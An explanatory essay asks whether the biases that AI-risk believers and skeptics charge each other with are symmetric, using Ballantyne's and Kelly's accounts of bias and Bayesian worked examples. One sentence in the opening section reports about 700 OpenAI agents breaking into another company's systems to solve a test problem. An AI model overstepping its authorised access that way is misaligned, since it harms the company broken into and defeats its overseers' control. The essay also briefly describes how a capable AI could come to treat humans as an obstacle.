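# Are the biases of AI risk believers and skeptics symmetric?

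## The two camps and what each says about the other's motives

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future from humanity. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) notes that in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would benefit people only if they could control it. Debate about superhuman AI spread through online forums in the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who made the danger widely known, at first expected such AI to be friendly and only later concluded that it could lead to extinction. The dispute made headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the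 leading AI developers, resigned and accused them of gambling with humanity's future.

AI risk believers worry mainly that people will lose control of AI, because a program given a goal may take steps toward it that nobody wanted. In July 2026, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems to solve a test problem. Believers argue that such steps could do more harm as people hand over more decisions, and that a system far more capable than its makers might come to treat humans as an obstacle. Skeptics usually reply that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, and that societies have tended to notice dangerous problems and fix them.

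Skeptics accuse people who fear extinction from AI of apocalyptic thinking, self-importance and dependence on safety funding. Believers accuse skeptics of normalcy bias and of protecting their commercial interests and professional identity. The two lists look alike, but setting both aside and returning to the arguments about AI risk is sound only if the biases are symmetric in the right sense.

### Who is in each camp

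*The concerned* believe AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or permanent loss of human control. *Skeptics* believe this chance is very small, or too speculative to act on, whatever they think of AI's other harms.

People concerned about AI risk give widely varying estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI systems in line with human values, puts it above 10% within a decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he calls "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% and gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate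 for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Yudkowsky gives no percentage, but he and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute. By its end, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the median concerned expert put it at 20%. The skeptics were mostly forecasters with outstanding track records, and many of them thought their own estimate worryingly high. Other skeptics distrust such numbers altogether. In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the data journalist Amanda Shendruk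 complains that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it and draws attention away from what the industry is doing.

Many AI researchers fall between the two camps. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed them since 2016, asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year before, and the mean was 18.3%, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about a tenth of the people invited replied. A quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, so both camps are well represented in the profession. People's estimates may also depend on how fast they expect AI to advance. In mid-2026 the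 median expert on a standing panel gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

A skeptic in this sense can still worry a great deal about AI. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that only 3% of the answers named existential risk, while 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% incorrect or inappropriate use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% lost jobs. One respondent, a skeptic by the definition above, was not worried about rogue superintelligence but was worried about people using much "stupider" AI for their own benefit. The 3% does not measure the size of the concerned camp, because a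 researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still name misinformation. Another 4% of answers were about keeping AI aligned with human values and under human control, which is close to the same fear.

Suspicion about motives also extends to surveys that try to measure how many people hold each view. O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts surveys partly because an organization focused on existential risk runs them.

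Some of the people concerned about AI risk work in the industry. Co-founders of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to coordinate a global slowdown, and in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favor of a slower pace.

### What counts as a bias

A *bias* is anything other than the evidence that consistently pushes someone's judgment in one direction. A thermometer that always reads two degrees high is biased. A forecaster whose errors follow no pattern is inaccurate but not biased. A *charge of bias* is the claim that someone holds a view because of a bias, offered as a reason to discount the view.

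*Motivated reasoning*, the main bias on both lists, means judging evidence more favorably when it supports what one wants to believe. People who do this aren't necessarily lying. They typically feel they are being fair, even though they ask only whether a welcome argument could be right, but whether they are forced to accept an unwelcome one. But some biases don't involve wishes. For example, a person may expect next year to resemble last year out of a habit that has served them well.

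### What skeptics say drives concern

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, set out much of the list in his letter *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published on 30 October 2024 in The Batch, the newsletter of his teaching company DeepLearning.AI. A year earlier, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, he had argued that AI was unlikely to cause extinction and that the fear of it was scaring young people away from the field. In the 2024 letter he takes that as settled, opens by asking why well-informed people worry about unrealistic dangers, and looks for the answer in incentives and psychology.

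The charge of apocalyptic appeal is that stories about the end of the world attract people whatever the evidence, because they offer drama and the hope of rescue, and that AI catastrophe is the latest one. Skeptics have called people worried about AI "crypto-religious" and "AI Apocalypsarians". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and podcaster, makes a more sociological version of the charge in a New York Times column, which Singal's *Will AI Kill You?* reports and disputes. Newport's target is the Rationalists, a movement Yudkowsky founded to help people overcome their biases. Newport argues that leading AI figures speak in apocalyptic tones because Rationalists have always talked about AI that way and anyone in their circles who talked differently would seem uninformed, not because they have private evidence.

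Critics accuse believers in AI risk of self-importance, because belief in the danger flatters the believer. A reader commenting on the 2023 forecasting exercise said that if the concerned are right, they are among the most important people who have ever lived. Ng writes that warnings win attention easily and let the speaker "play savior". He also describes how this could affect a researcher who began in good faith. The researcher makes a mild statement about danger, receives praise or attention for it, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, the wish to stay consistent with earlier statements, which psychologists call commitment and consistency bias, keeps the researcher moving in the same direction.

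The modest form of the funding charge is that people whose salaries come from AI safety grants would lose by finding that AI is safe. The charge is familiar enough that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), who sympathize with the concerned, deny in a footnote to *AI Risk Skepticism* that safety research could be a scheme to collect money. Ng directs his charge at businesses. He says companies that train large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those who release their models openly. He also says some entrepreneurs have used the supposed danger to excite investors, since a technology that can destroy the world must be worth a lot. Others, he says, stand to sell help in complying with the rules they lobby for, and he points to a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed California law on AI safety. Some people exposed to the charge raise it themselves. In a series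 of filmed interviews with laboratory staff, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Some of Ng's items are not biases as defined above. An entrepreneur who talks up the danger to impress investors may believe none of it. Her fault is then insincerity, and her real opinion may be sound. The researcher who is led by praise to make stronger and stronger statements does believe them. When Coxon wrote of his former colleagues' fears, "This is not a marketing stunt," he was answering the charge of insincerity.

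### What the concerned say drives dismissal

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) is an early academic version of the opposing list. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts skeptics by what he sees as the source of their error. Most of his categories concern knowledge. They cover skeptics who have no training in AI safety, are experts in another branch of AI, have not read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the argument. Motives come last, under conflict of interest and bias. He calls skeptics smart and ethical, but like Ng, he starts by assuming the other side is mistaken and then explains the mistake.

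Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect things to go on roughly as they always have, and so to underestimate unprecedented disasters. Yampolskiy lists a close relative, optimism bias, which is the belief that misfortune is less likely to strike oneself. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come closer to accusing skeptics of normalcy bias when they write that skeptics are too confident that people will adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier changes, and that the past is an unreliable guide to this kind of technology. They are responding to a common argument among optimists, that nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K computer bug all inspired predictions of doom, and people dealt with each problem as it came. Optimists treat this record as evidence, and the charge is that normalcy bias leads them to give it too much weight.

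The commercial motive for dismissing AI risk is easier to explain. Yampolskiy recalls the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and the oil companies that rejected concerns about the climate "despite knowing better". He adds that careers, stock options and funding all depend on unobstructed AI development, so a developer would find it very hard to accept that the product might be unsafe. Singal makes a similar point about Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who has urged people not to panic. Singal thinks it silly to treat Huang as unbiased, since he has more reason than anyone to oppose alarm. Singal also discloses his own leanings, as a donor to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI risk.

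The concerned also attribute skepticism to professional identity, arguing that a person who has built a life around AI does not want to hear that the work endangers everyone. Yampolskiy lists reputation and prestige alongside salary among the things a developer stands to lose. He also quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that a machine that outperforms humans could undermine people's sense of their own worth, and that some might therefore reject information about it even if it is true. In informal arguments, the concerned also cite denial as a way of coping with anxiety, fear of looking foolish in front of respected colleagues, the lack of a clear mental picture of how a catastrophe would unfold, and distaste for excitable activists.

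The accusers on both sides show some unease about judging other people's motives. Ng ends by conceding that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", and says this is why he usually argues about policies on their merits. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy promise in their introduction to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but some pages later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether a skeptic has an ulterior motive.

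### Three meanings of "symmetric"

Someone who calls the two camps' biases symmetric may mean that each camp faces about as many accusations of bias as the other, and that each accusation sounds about as believable as its counterpart. Readers can check this just by reading the lists of accusations. Because this is a claim about accusations, it could be true even if all of them were false.

A stronger claim is that biases push believers toward alarm about as hard as they push skeptics toward calm. Matching lists of biases do not establish this. A taste for apocalyptic stories might barely change a careful person's estimate of the risk while a large shareholding changes it a lot, or the reverse might be true.

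The claim that matters most to an outsider is that the biases cancel, because she could then ignore both lists. But equally large biases do not necessarily cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that bias has multiplied the concerned group's estimate by ten, to 20%, and divided the skeptics' estimate by ten, to 0.12%. The corrected estimates are 2% and 1.2%. If the outsider takes the ordinary average of the two camps, she gets about 10% before the correction and 1.6% after it, so the biases did not cancel. If she takes the geometric mean (the square root of the product), she gets about 1.5% both times. The biases then cancel exactly, because the geometric mean treats tenfold errors upward and downward alike.

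People who deny that the biases are symmetric usually think one side is more biased, but they disagree about which. The reader who commented on the 2023 exercise judged the situation "not very symmetric" because AI safety researchers have a sense of historic importance at stake, while the forecasters in the skeptical group would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3%. Singal, looking at Huang, thinks the people playing down the risk have the stronger incentive. Both could be right, because the reader compares safety researchers with forecasters who have no stake in AI, while Singal compares Rationalists with the head of a company that sells the chips.

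## Working out what a charge of bias can show

### The Alexander–Pinker exchange

In September 2026 Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker, who agree about most things, argued about the difference between attacking an idea and attacking the people who hold it. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI exterminates humanity. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has doubted such scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*.

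On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate, with money at stake. In another post that day he complained that Pinker's main contributions to the public discussion had been to say, or to boost others saying, that people worried about AI fear it only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid. Pinker declined the debate six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that he admired Alexander and had never called him names. He stood by his view that most extinction scenarios are preposterous, but added that "attacking an idea should not be confused with attacking a person".

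Alexander replied that he found Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable", but he still answered Pinker's arguments. Pinker had objected that people worried about AI risk treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to superintelligence, when any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answered that later AI models beat earlier ones at almost everything, and he cited a study in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He also mentioned a joke paper that argues no machine can be larger than a person, because every object is big in some ways and small in others.

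A reader can judge this part of the dispute without knowing anything about either man, because the 80% figure would be just as good or bad if a stranger had written Alexander's reply.

Pinker's distinction between calling an idea "preposterous" and calling a person "paranoid" is sound, but it leaves out the kind of remark that Alexander minded most. "You fear AI because you are male" is an explanation of how a person came to hold an idea, and it becomes a charge of bias when people offer it as a reason to ignore the idea. Whether it gives anyone a reason to change their mind about AI depends on what they rely on the accused person for.

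### Why a biased person can be right

In *The Bias Fallacy*, the cognitive scientist Nick Byrd gives a name to the step from "they're biased" to "they're wrong". He points out that the conclusion does not follow, because a person can be both biased and correct. For example, a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still correctly shows that boiling water is hotter than ice.

Logicians call the more general mistake the *genetic fallacy*, which means judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence for the structure, but chemists tested the idea and found that it was right.

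Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, comes close to the fallacy in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. He calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction and films. He may be right about where many people got the idea. Someone who learns that a film was her only reason for believing in the risk should conclude that she has no reason to believe in it, but she has not gained a reason to think it false. Kaplan also says that the risk is improbable, and compares it to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. That claim needs evidence beyond where the idea came from.

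C. S. Lewis made fun of this habit in a 1940s essay called "Bulverism". His invented character Ezekiel Bulver, as a small boy, hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father only says so because he is a man. Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone again, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain how the opponent became so silly.

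Lewis's remedy was to check whether a belief is wrong before explaining it by bias. If a man works out that he has a large balance at the bank and someone suspects wishful thinking, the only way to find out is to go through the sums. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter, and if they are wrong, his wishes may help explain the mistake. Lewis also noticed that both sides can use Bulver's method equally well. Critics told him that clergymen had every reason to want Christianity to be true, and he could answer that plenty of modern people had every reason to want it to be false.

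Ng and Yampolskiy both fail Lewis's standard because they allege bias before showing that their opponents are wrong, although readers can at least check the calculations in Ng's earlier article.

Byrd denies that bias always makes error more likely. He says a researcher studying smoking and cancer who records smoking habits and ignores favorite colors has a useful bias toward relevant evidence. This example uses "bias" in a broad sense. The researcher ignores favorite colors because of what they know about cancer, whereas a bias in the narrower sense is a push from something other than the evidence. That kind of bias does tend to make a person less reliable, though any particular belief of theirs may be true.

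### When it matters who is speaking

A reader of Byrd's post objected that people who call a source biased may mean that it has often been wrong before and is probably wrong again. Byrd agreed that this would be a respectable argument about probability, but he doubted that most people who talk about bias are making it.

The argument is respectable because people cannot check everything. In an older passage collected on the quotations page *Steven Pinker*, Alexander wrote that instead of wondering whether to respect Pinker, readers should treat him as a black box that produces ideas and arguments, and evaluate each one. This works well for arguments whose steps are all on the page, but badly for a bare number. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), his reply of 23 November, Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in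 three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical commentary on the exchange, quotes Pinker as calling such odds "moods with decimal points". A reader who adopts one in four because Alexander says so is trusting his judgment, so anything that distorts it matters to her.

Much of the public debate consists of testimony like this. Coxon says that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, but outsiders cannot easily verify what his colleagues believe. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticizes journalists for showing too little curiosity about where such warnings came from and for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. A charge of bias is a relevant reply to that assumption. Duncan (2026) makes this kind of reply in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, where he examines the history of the rationalist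 movement because its alumni now ask for public trust. Even if his essay were entirely accurate, it would bear only on how far to trust them, not on whether Alexander's argument about test scores is sound.

An argument can also rely on trust even when a reader can check every step, because she may not know what the author left out. She has to trust the author to have looked for contrary evidence and reported it, and bias can distort that search even if every sentence is true.

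A speaker's past mistakes are often better evidence of his reliability than his motives are. Alexander says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI models would become much more capable, and that newer models then did what he had thought unlikely. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item on the September letter, Pinker concedes that he underestimated language models. This record is a good reason to trust him less on how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to distrust him on the separate question of whether a very capable AI would turn against people.

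President Trump has made a cruder argument of this type. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which he says that the people who warn about AI are the same people who warned about climate change, which he calls a hoax. This would show a record of false alarms only if the climate warnings were false and the same people had made them. Trump also accuses the warners of bias without giving evidence, predicting that the public will find out they are "working for people" who do not have America's interests at heart.

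### Ballantyne's conditions

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) examines when we are entitled to discount what someone says because they are biased. The reasoning starts from the premise that a thinker is biased about a question and concludes that we have reason to put less confidence in what that thinker reports about it. Ballantyne thinks the step from premise to conclusion is fairly safe, but that it is hard to find a good reason to accept the premise.

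Someone might treat an opponent's disagreement as evidence of bias, reasoning that "I am right, so she is wrong, and since she is as clever and well informed as I am, she must be biased." This is a formal version of Bulver's discovery. Ballantyne calls it dogmatic dismissal and rejects it because it would let anyone dismiss any critic, even one who knew more.

There is better reason to charge people with bias when the evidence leaves room for only one answer. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen photographs taken from space, so something other than evidence must be keeping them in the society. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning but thinks that few disputes people care about are so clear. The dispute over extinction by AI is surely not, given that Hinton, who takes the danger seriously, says nobody knows how to estimate it.

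People may also appeal to their own neutrality. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who suspects that he knows himself better than many other academics know themselves, and so feels able to discount some of their disagreement. Ballantyne responds by citing the *bias blind spot*, a well-documented tendency to see more bias in other people than in oneself. People judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which can't detect most biases. In one experiment, students who opposed the US president's decision to invade Iraq thought him more driven by self-interest than students who supported it did. Ballantyne compares this to a pilot at high altitude who knows that thin air impairs judgment without the pilot noticing. She needs an oxygen detector because her calculations will feel fine either way.

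Expertise does not seem to help people much in detecting their own biases. Ballantyne reports that two leading researchers on correcting for bias were "rather pessimistic" about people's ability to do it, even that of psychologists who knew the literature. In his September letter, Pinker calls Alexander and himself "rationalists" who want discussion free of cognitive biases. Pinker is a psychologist and Alexander a psychiatrist, but on this evidence neither should be very confident that he is free of bias.

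Ballantyne sees more promise in pointing to a known source of bias. He borrows an example from another philosopher, David Christensen. At a school music contest you think that Kirsten clearly played better than Aksel, and the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can now discount his opinion without insisting that yours is correct, because parents are poor judges of their own children. Ballantyne asks for four things before anyone reasons like this:

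1. The factor really does tend to bias judgments on the question.
2. The factor applies to the person whose word is in doubt.
3. Nothing known about the person offsets it. Aksel's father might be a professional contest judge with training in how to avoid favoritism.
4. Whoever is doing the discounting has made a proper search for such offsetting facts, since otherwise anyone could meet the third condition by not looking.

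The same factor must also not apply to the person doing the discounting, or the method "will explode in our hands".

Someone might charge that an AI safety researcher gives alarming estimates because grants pay her salary. It is usually easy to find out whether she has grants, but much harder to establish whether grants push estimates upward. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people cynically overestimated how biased others would be. Settling this question without first deciding who is right about AI is a separate problem. Anyone assessing the charge also has to look for offsetting facts, such as a better-paid job she turned down or a record of accurate forecasts. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting exercise had such a record, which should count in their favor when someone accuses them of normalcy bias.

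People who allege bias have to meet the same standard as those they accuse. Ng suspects some companies of raising alarm for profit, and he runs a company that teaches people to build AI. Yampolskiy lists careers and funding among the things that sway developers, and he has a career in AI safety. Their own interests don't prove either man wrong, but neither can hold a financial motive against his opponents and exempt himself without explaining the difference.

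Ballantyne concludes that in hard cases people often cannot meet the conditions, and that they should therefore hold controversial views less confidently than they do. Failing to meet the conditions means only that nobody has yet justified discounting the other person, not that she is unbiased.

### How much a biased warning is worth

Suppose the conditions are met. A listener still needs to know how far to discount, and for that she can use a *likelihood ratio*, which is the number of times more probable a statement is if a claim is true than if it is false. The rule that connects it to belief, known as Bayes' theorem, is short when one writes probabilities as odds:

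odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% prior that AI poses a real danger of extinction. A researcher she trusts would warn the public with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, because honest people sometimes raise false alarms. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so a warning moves her odds from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises her probability to 25%.

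Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 imagined cases, the danger is real in 100, and the researcher warns in 90 of those. In the other 900 the danger is not real, but he still warns in 270. So 90 of his 360 warnings, or a quarter, are correct.

If funding pressure makes him more likely to warn when there is nothing to fear, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.5 and his warning raises her probability only to about 14%. If the pressure is so strong that he would warn with probability 0.9 whether or not there is anything to fear, the ratio is 1 and his warning leaves her at 10%.

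The same arithmetic applies to a skeptic under commercial pressure to be reassuring. The table starts from a prior of 10% in every row.

| Statement | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning, no pressure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 25% |
| Warning, some pressure | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 14% |
| Warning, overwhelming pressure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
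| Reassurance, no pressure | 0.3 | 0.9 | about 3.6% |
| Reassurance, some pressure | 0.6 | 0.9 | about 6.9% |
| Reassurance, overwhelming pressure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |

In both halves of the table, more pressure brings the estimate back toward 10% and never past it. Bias can empty testimony of weight, but it does not by itself make the testimony evidence for the opposite. A listener who proves that a safety researcher is wholly captured by his funders has earned the right to ignore him, and should go back to whatever she believed before he spoke. She has not learned that AI is safe. In the same way, showing that a chip executive would say soothing things whatever the facts does not show that AI is dangerous. (With several speakers the sums become more complicated, since one pressure may be moving all of them.)

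The weight a warning deserves depends on the ratio between the probability that the person would give it if the danger were real and the probability that they would give it if it weren't. An outspoken person might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and a shy person 0.3 and 0.1. The outspoken person warns three times as often, but both ratios are 3, so their warnings deserve the same weight. An accuser therefore has to show that praise or money makes someone's false alarms more common relative to true ones, not just that it makes them speak up more.

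A known pressure can also make it very informative when someone acts against it. Suppose the funding gives the researcher a 0.99 probability of warning if the danger is real and a 0.6 probability if it is not. If he still doesn't warn, her estimate drops from 10% to about 0.3%. If the researcher with no funding pressure didn't warn, her estimate would drop only to about 1.6%.

All these probabilities are invented. Nobody can observe how often a researcher would issue warnings in a world where AI is safe, so people estimate the second column from past behavior or guess it. An accuser who puts the figure at 0.9 and a defender who puts it at 0.3 can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about how much evidence the warning provides.

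### When a warning is evidence of safety

Bias makes a statement evidence against its own truth only when the speaker is less likely to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then below 1, and hearing the statement should lower a listener's confidence in it. Suppose an AI company hints at imaginary dangers because they make its product sound powerful, but would hide a real one for fear of regulators. If it would warn with probability 0.3 when the danger is real and 0.6 when it is not, its warning should lower a listener's estimate of the probability of danger from 10% to about 5%.

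In the same way, reassurance can be evidence of danger, as in Yampolskiy's comparison with the tobacco companies (Section 1). A firm with a deadly product may be more likely to advertise its safety than a firm with a harmless one. If the probability of a safety campaign is 0.6 for a deadly product and 0.3 for a harmless one, seeing a campaign should raise the estimated probability that the product is deadly from 10% to about 18%.

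This exception requires more than a speaker with a motive. A company that would exaggerate a small danger to impress investors might also warn about a large one, in which case its warning is weak evidence of danger. To treat the warning as evidence of safety, a skeptic would need some reason to think the company would stay quiet if the danger were real.

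## Finding a standard of bias that does not assume the answer

Ballantyne asks anyone who alleges bias to show that some factor distorts judgment on the question. This is possible at a music contest because neutral listeners can say how well Kirsten and Aksel played, and anyone can compare the father's verdict with theirs. Nobody can make such a comparison for the probability that AI causes human extinction. To claim that money raises an estimate, an accuser needs some idea of what the estimate would have been without the money, and the obvious candidate is the accuser's own estimate.

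### Bias as departure from a standard

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, takes up this problem in his book *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). He writes that bias "involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in Public Discourse, 2023). For example, a biased coin departs from the standard of landing heads half the time, and a referee who favors the home team departs from the standard of impartiality.

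Critics have pointed to errors that follow a pattern but don't seem to be biases. For example, someone might make the same mistake every time he does long division, or a referee might misread one rule and always penalize the attacking player in a certain kind of collision, which hurts both teams equally. Kelly's answer relies partly on a neutral sense of "bias", as when people call a coin biased without criticizing it. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that this distinction doesn't save the account, and doubts that "bias" has a neutral sense at all. Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025) replies to him and two other critics.

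Some errors about AI could be of this innocent kind. A forecaster who gives a very low probability to any event that has never happened, good or bad, may underestimate the risk from AI without wanting it to be low. An outsider should correct for this rule just as she would correct for wishful thinking.

It makes more sense to measure bias against what the evidence supports than against the truth. People who watched the sky and concluded that the sun goes around the earth were wrong, but it seems odd to call them biased, because they followed the evidence they had. If AI turns out to be harmless, a person who put the risk at 20% in 2026 may still have read that year's evidence correctly. This standard doesn't solve the accuser's problem, though, because the two camps also disagree about what the evidence supports.

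### What each camp has to think of the other

Kelly argues that, partly as a matter of logic, our views on a topic limit whom we can regard as biased about it. In many disagreements, he says, a rational person has to see her opponents as biased even if she knows nothing about how they reached their views.

Suppose Maria and Tom have thought equally carefully about AI, but Maria puts the risk of extinction at 20% and Tom puts it at 0.1%. If each believes the evidence supports their own figure, each has to believe the other's is wrong by a factor of 200. Maria could put Tom's error down to chance, but this gets harder if he also gives lower estimates than she thinks he should of how fast AI will improve, how likely it is to pursue goals of its own, and how likely people are to notice too late. Repeated errors in one direction look systematic. Tom can reason about Maria in the same way.

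This differs from the dogmatic dismissal that Ballantyne rejects, though it sounds similar, because a person can be committed to a conclusion without being entitled to use it. Maria's belief that Tom is biased rests on her 20% estimate, so she can't cite his bias as a further reason to keep that estimate.

An outsider looking at both camps has the same problem. The table shows how far off each camp seems to people with different estimates of their own.

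| Observer's own estimate | Maria (20%) seems | Tom (0.1%) seems |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | correct | 200 times too low |
| 5% | 4 times too high | 50 times too low |
| about 1.4% | 14 times too high | 14 times too low |
| 0.5% | 40 times too high | 5 times too low |
| 0.1% | 200 times too high | correct |

Only an observer who puts the risk at about 1.4% sees the two camps' errors as equal. If she measured errors in percentage points, the figure would be about 10%. So someone who calls the camps equally biased only because they seem equally far from the truth is in effect giving her own estimate of the risk.

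Even if Maria is right about the 20%, disagreement is also weaker evidence of bias than she may think. Suppose 1,000 people guess the weight of a crate, and their errors scatter evenly above and below the true weight. If we group together everyone who guessed too low, the whole group will have erred in the same direction, although nobody is biased. Skeptics are by definition people with low estimates, so Maria would find them all too low even if their mistakes were random. To detect a systematic bias, she has to look at their accuracy on questions other than the one used to group them.

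Kelly's account does explain why people usually answer a charge of bias with a countercharge. For *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018), Ditto, Liu and colleagues asked 951 visitors to a website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats and Republicans each thought the other party was much more biased. Alexander describes a similar result in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Experimenters showed partisans a video, meant to be neutral, about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Pro-Israel viewers thought it favored the Palestinians, and pro-Palestinian viewers thought it favored Israel.

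### Why people miss their own biases

The usual explanation of the bias blind spot, which Ballantyne relies on, is that introspection can't detect most biases. Kelly adds a simpler reason. Someone who checks herself for bias asks whether her view departs from the correct one, and her idea of the correct view is the view she already holds. Anyone who disagrees with her will therefore seem to depart from the correct view, even if she isn't vain. Kelly concludes that introspection is itself a biased method, because it misses real biases more often than it reports imaginary ones. In *Psychological Reflections in the Philosopher's Mirror*, Celniker and Ballantyne (2024) are largely enthusiastic about Kelly's theorizing.

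Laboratory studies consistently find a bias blind spot, but its meaning is less clear. In the first experiment of *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), 653 adults rated how much they and the average respondent showed each of 14 common biases. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave themselves an average of 4.20 and others 4.73, and they rated themselves lower on every bias. For self-interest, the bias closest to the charges about money, the figures were 4.66 and 5.08.

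Mandel and colleagues doubt that this is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. Participants in these studies first read that people in general show a certain bias. A cooperative person who is then asked about the average respondent will repeat this, but he has learned nothing definite about himself. This explanation predicts that ratings of others will cluster on the high side while self-ratings spread out, and they did. About 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale on average, while only about half rated themselves above it. This explanation did best of the three that the researchers tested.

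So it would be unwise to rely on the size of the gap in these experiments. Kelly's argument doesn't depend on that size, because it is about how people judge their opponents on a particular disputed question, while the experiments mostly ask people to compare themselves with an average stranger.

### Setting one's own view aside

If the problem comes from using one's own answer as the standard, the obvious remedy is to set that answer aside. The philosophers David Christensen and Adam Elga have both defended a rule of this sort. The *independence condition* requires people to judge an opponent's reliability on a disputed question without relying on their own reasoning about that question.

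Christensen's best-known example is about a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The friend who got $43 can't argue that the other must have made a mistake because the answer is $43. She could point out that he has had more wine, or that she checked her sum on paper, because those facts would be relevant whichever answer was right.

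Elga gives an example of what can happen without such a rule. Two people judge a long series of close races by eye and never learn the official results. If one of them assumes after every disagreement that she was right, she will build up a long list of the other's mistakes, and may conclude that she has better eyesight without checking any of the races. People in the AI debate can do the same. A believer may count every skeptical article as another case of denial, and a skeptic may count every new warning as another false alarm, although nobody yet knows whether the warnings are false.

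Under Elga's version of the rule, Maria should estimate, before she thinks about AI, how likely she is to be the one who is right if she and Tom disagree. Suppose they disagree about whether the risk is above 1%, so exactly one of them is right. On past technology questions with known answers, Maria was right 60% of the time and Tom 70%. If their errors are independent, the chance that only Maria is right is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%, and the chance that only Tom is right is 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. Given that they disagree, the probability that Maria is right is therefore 18/46, or about 39%.

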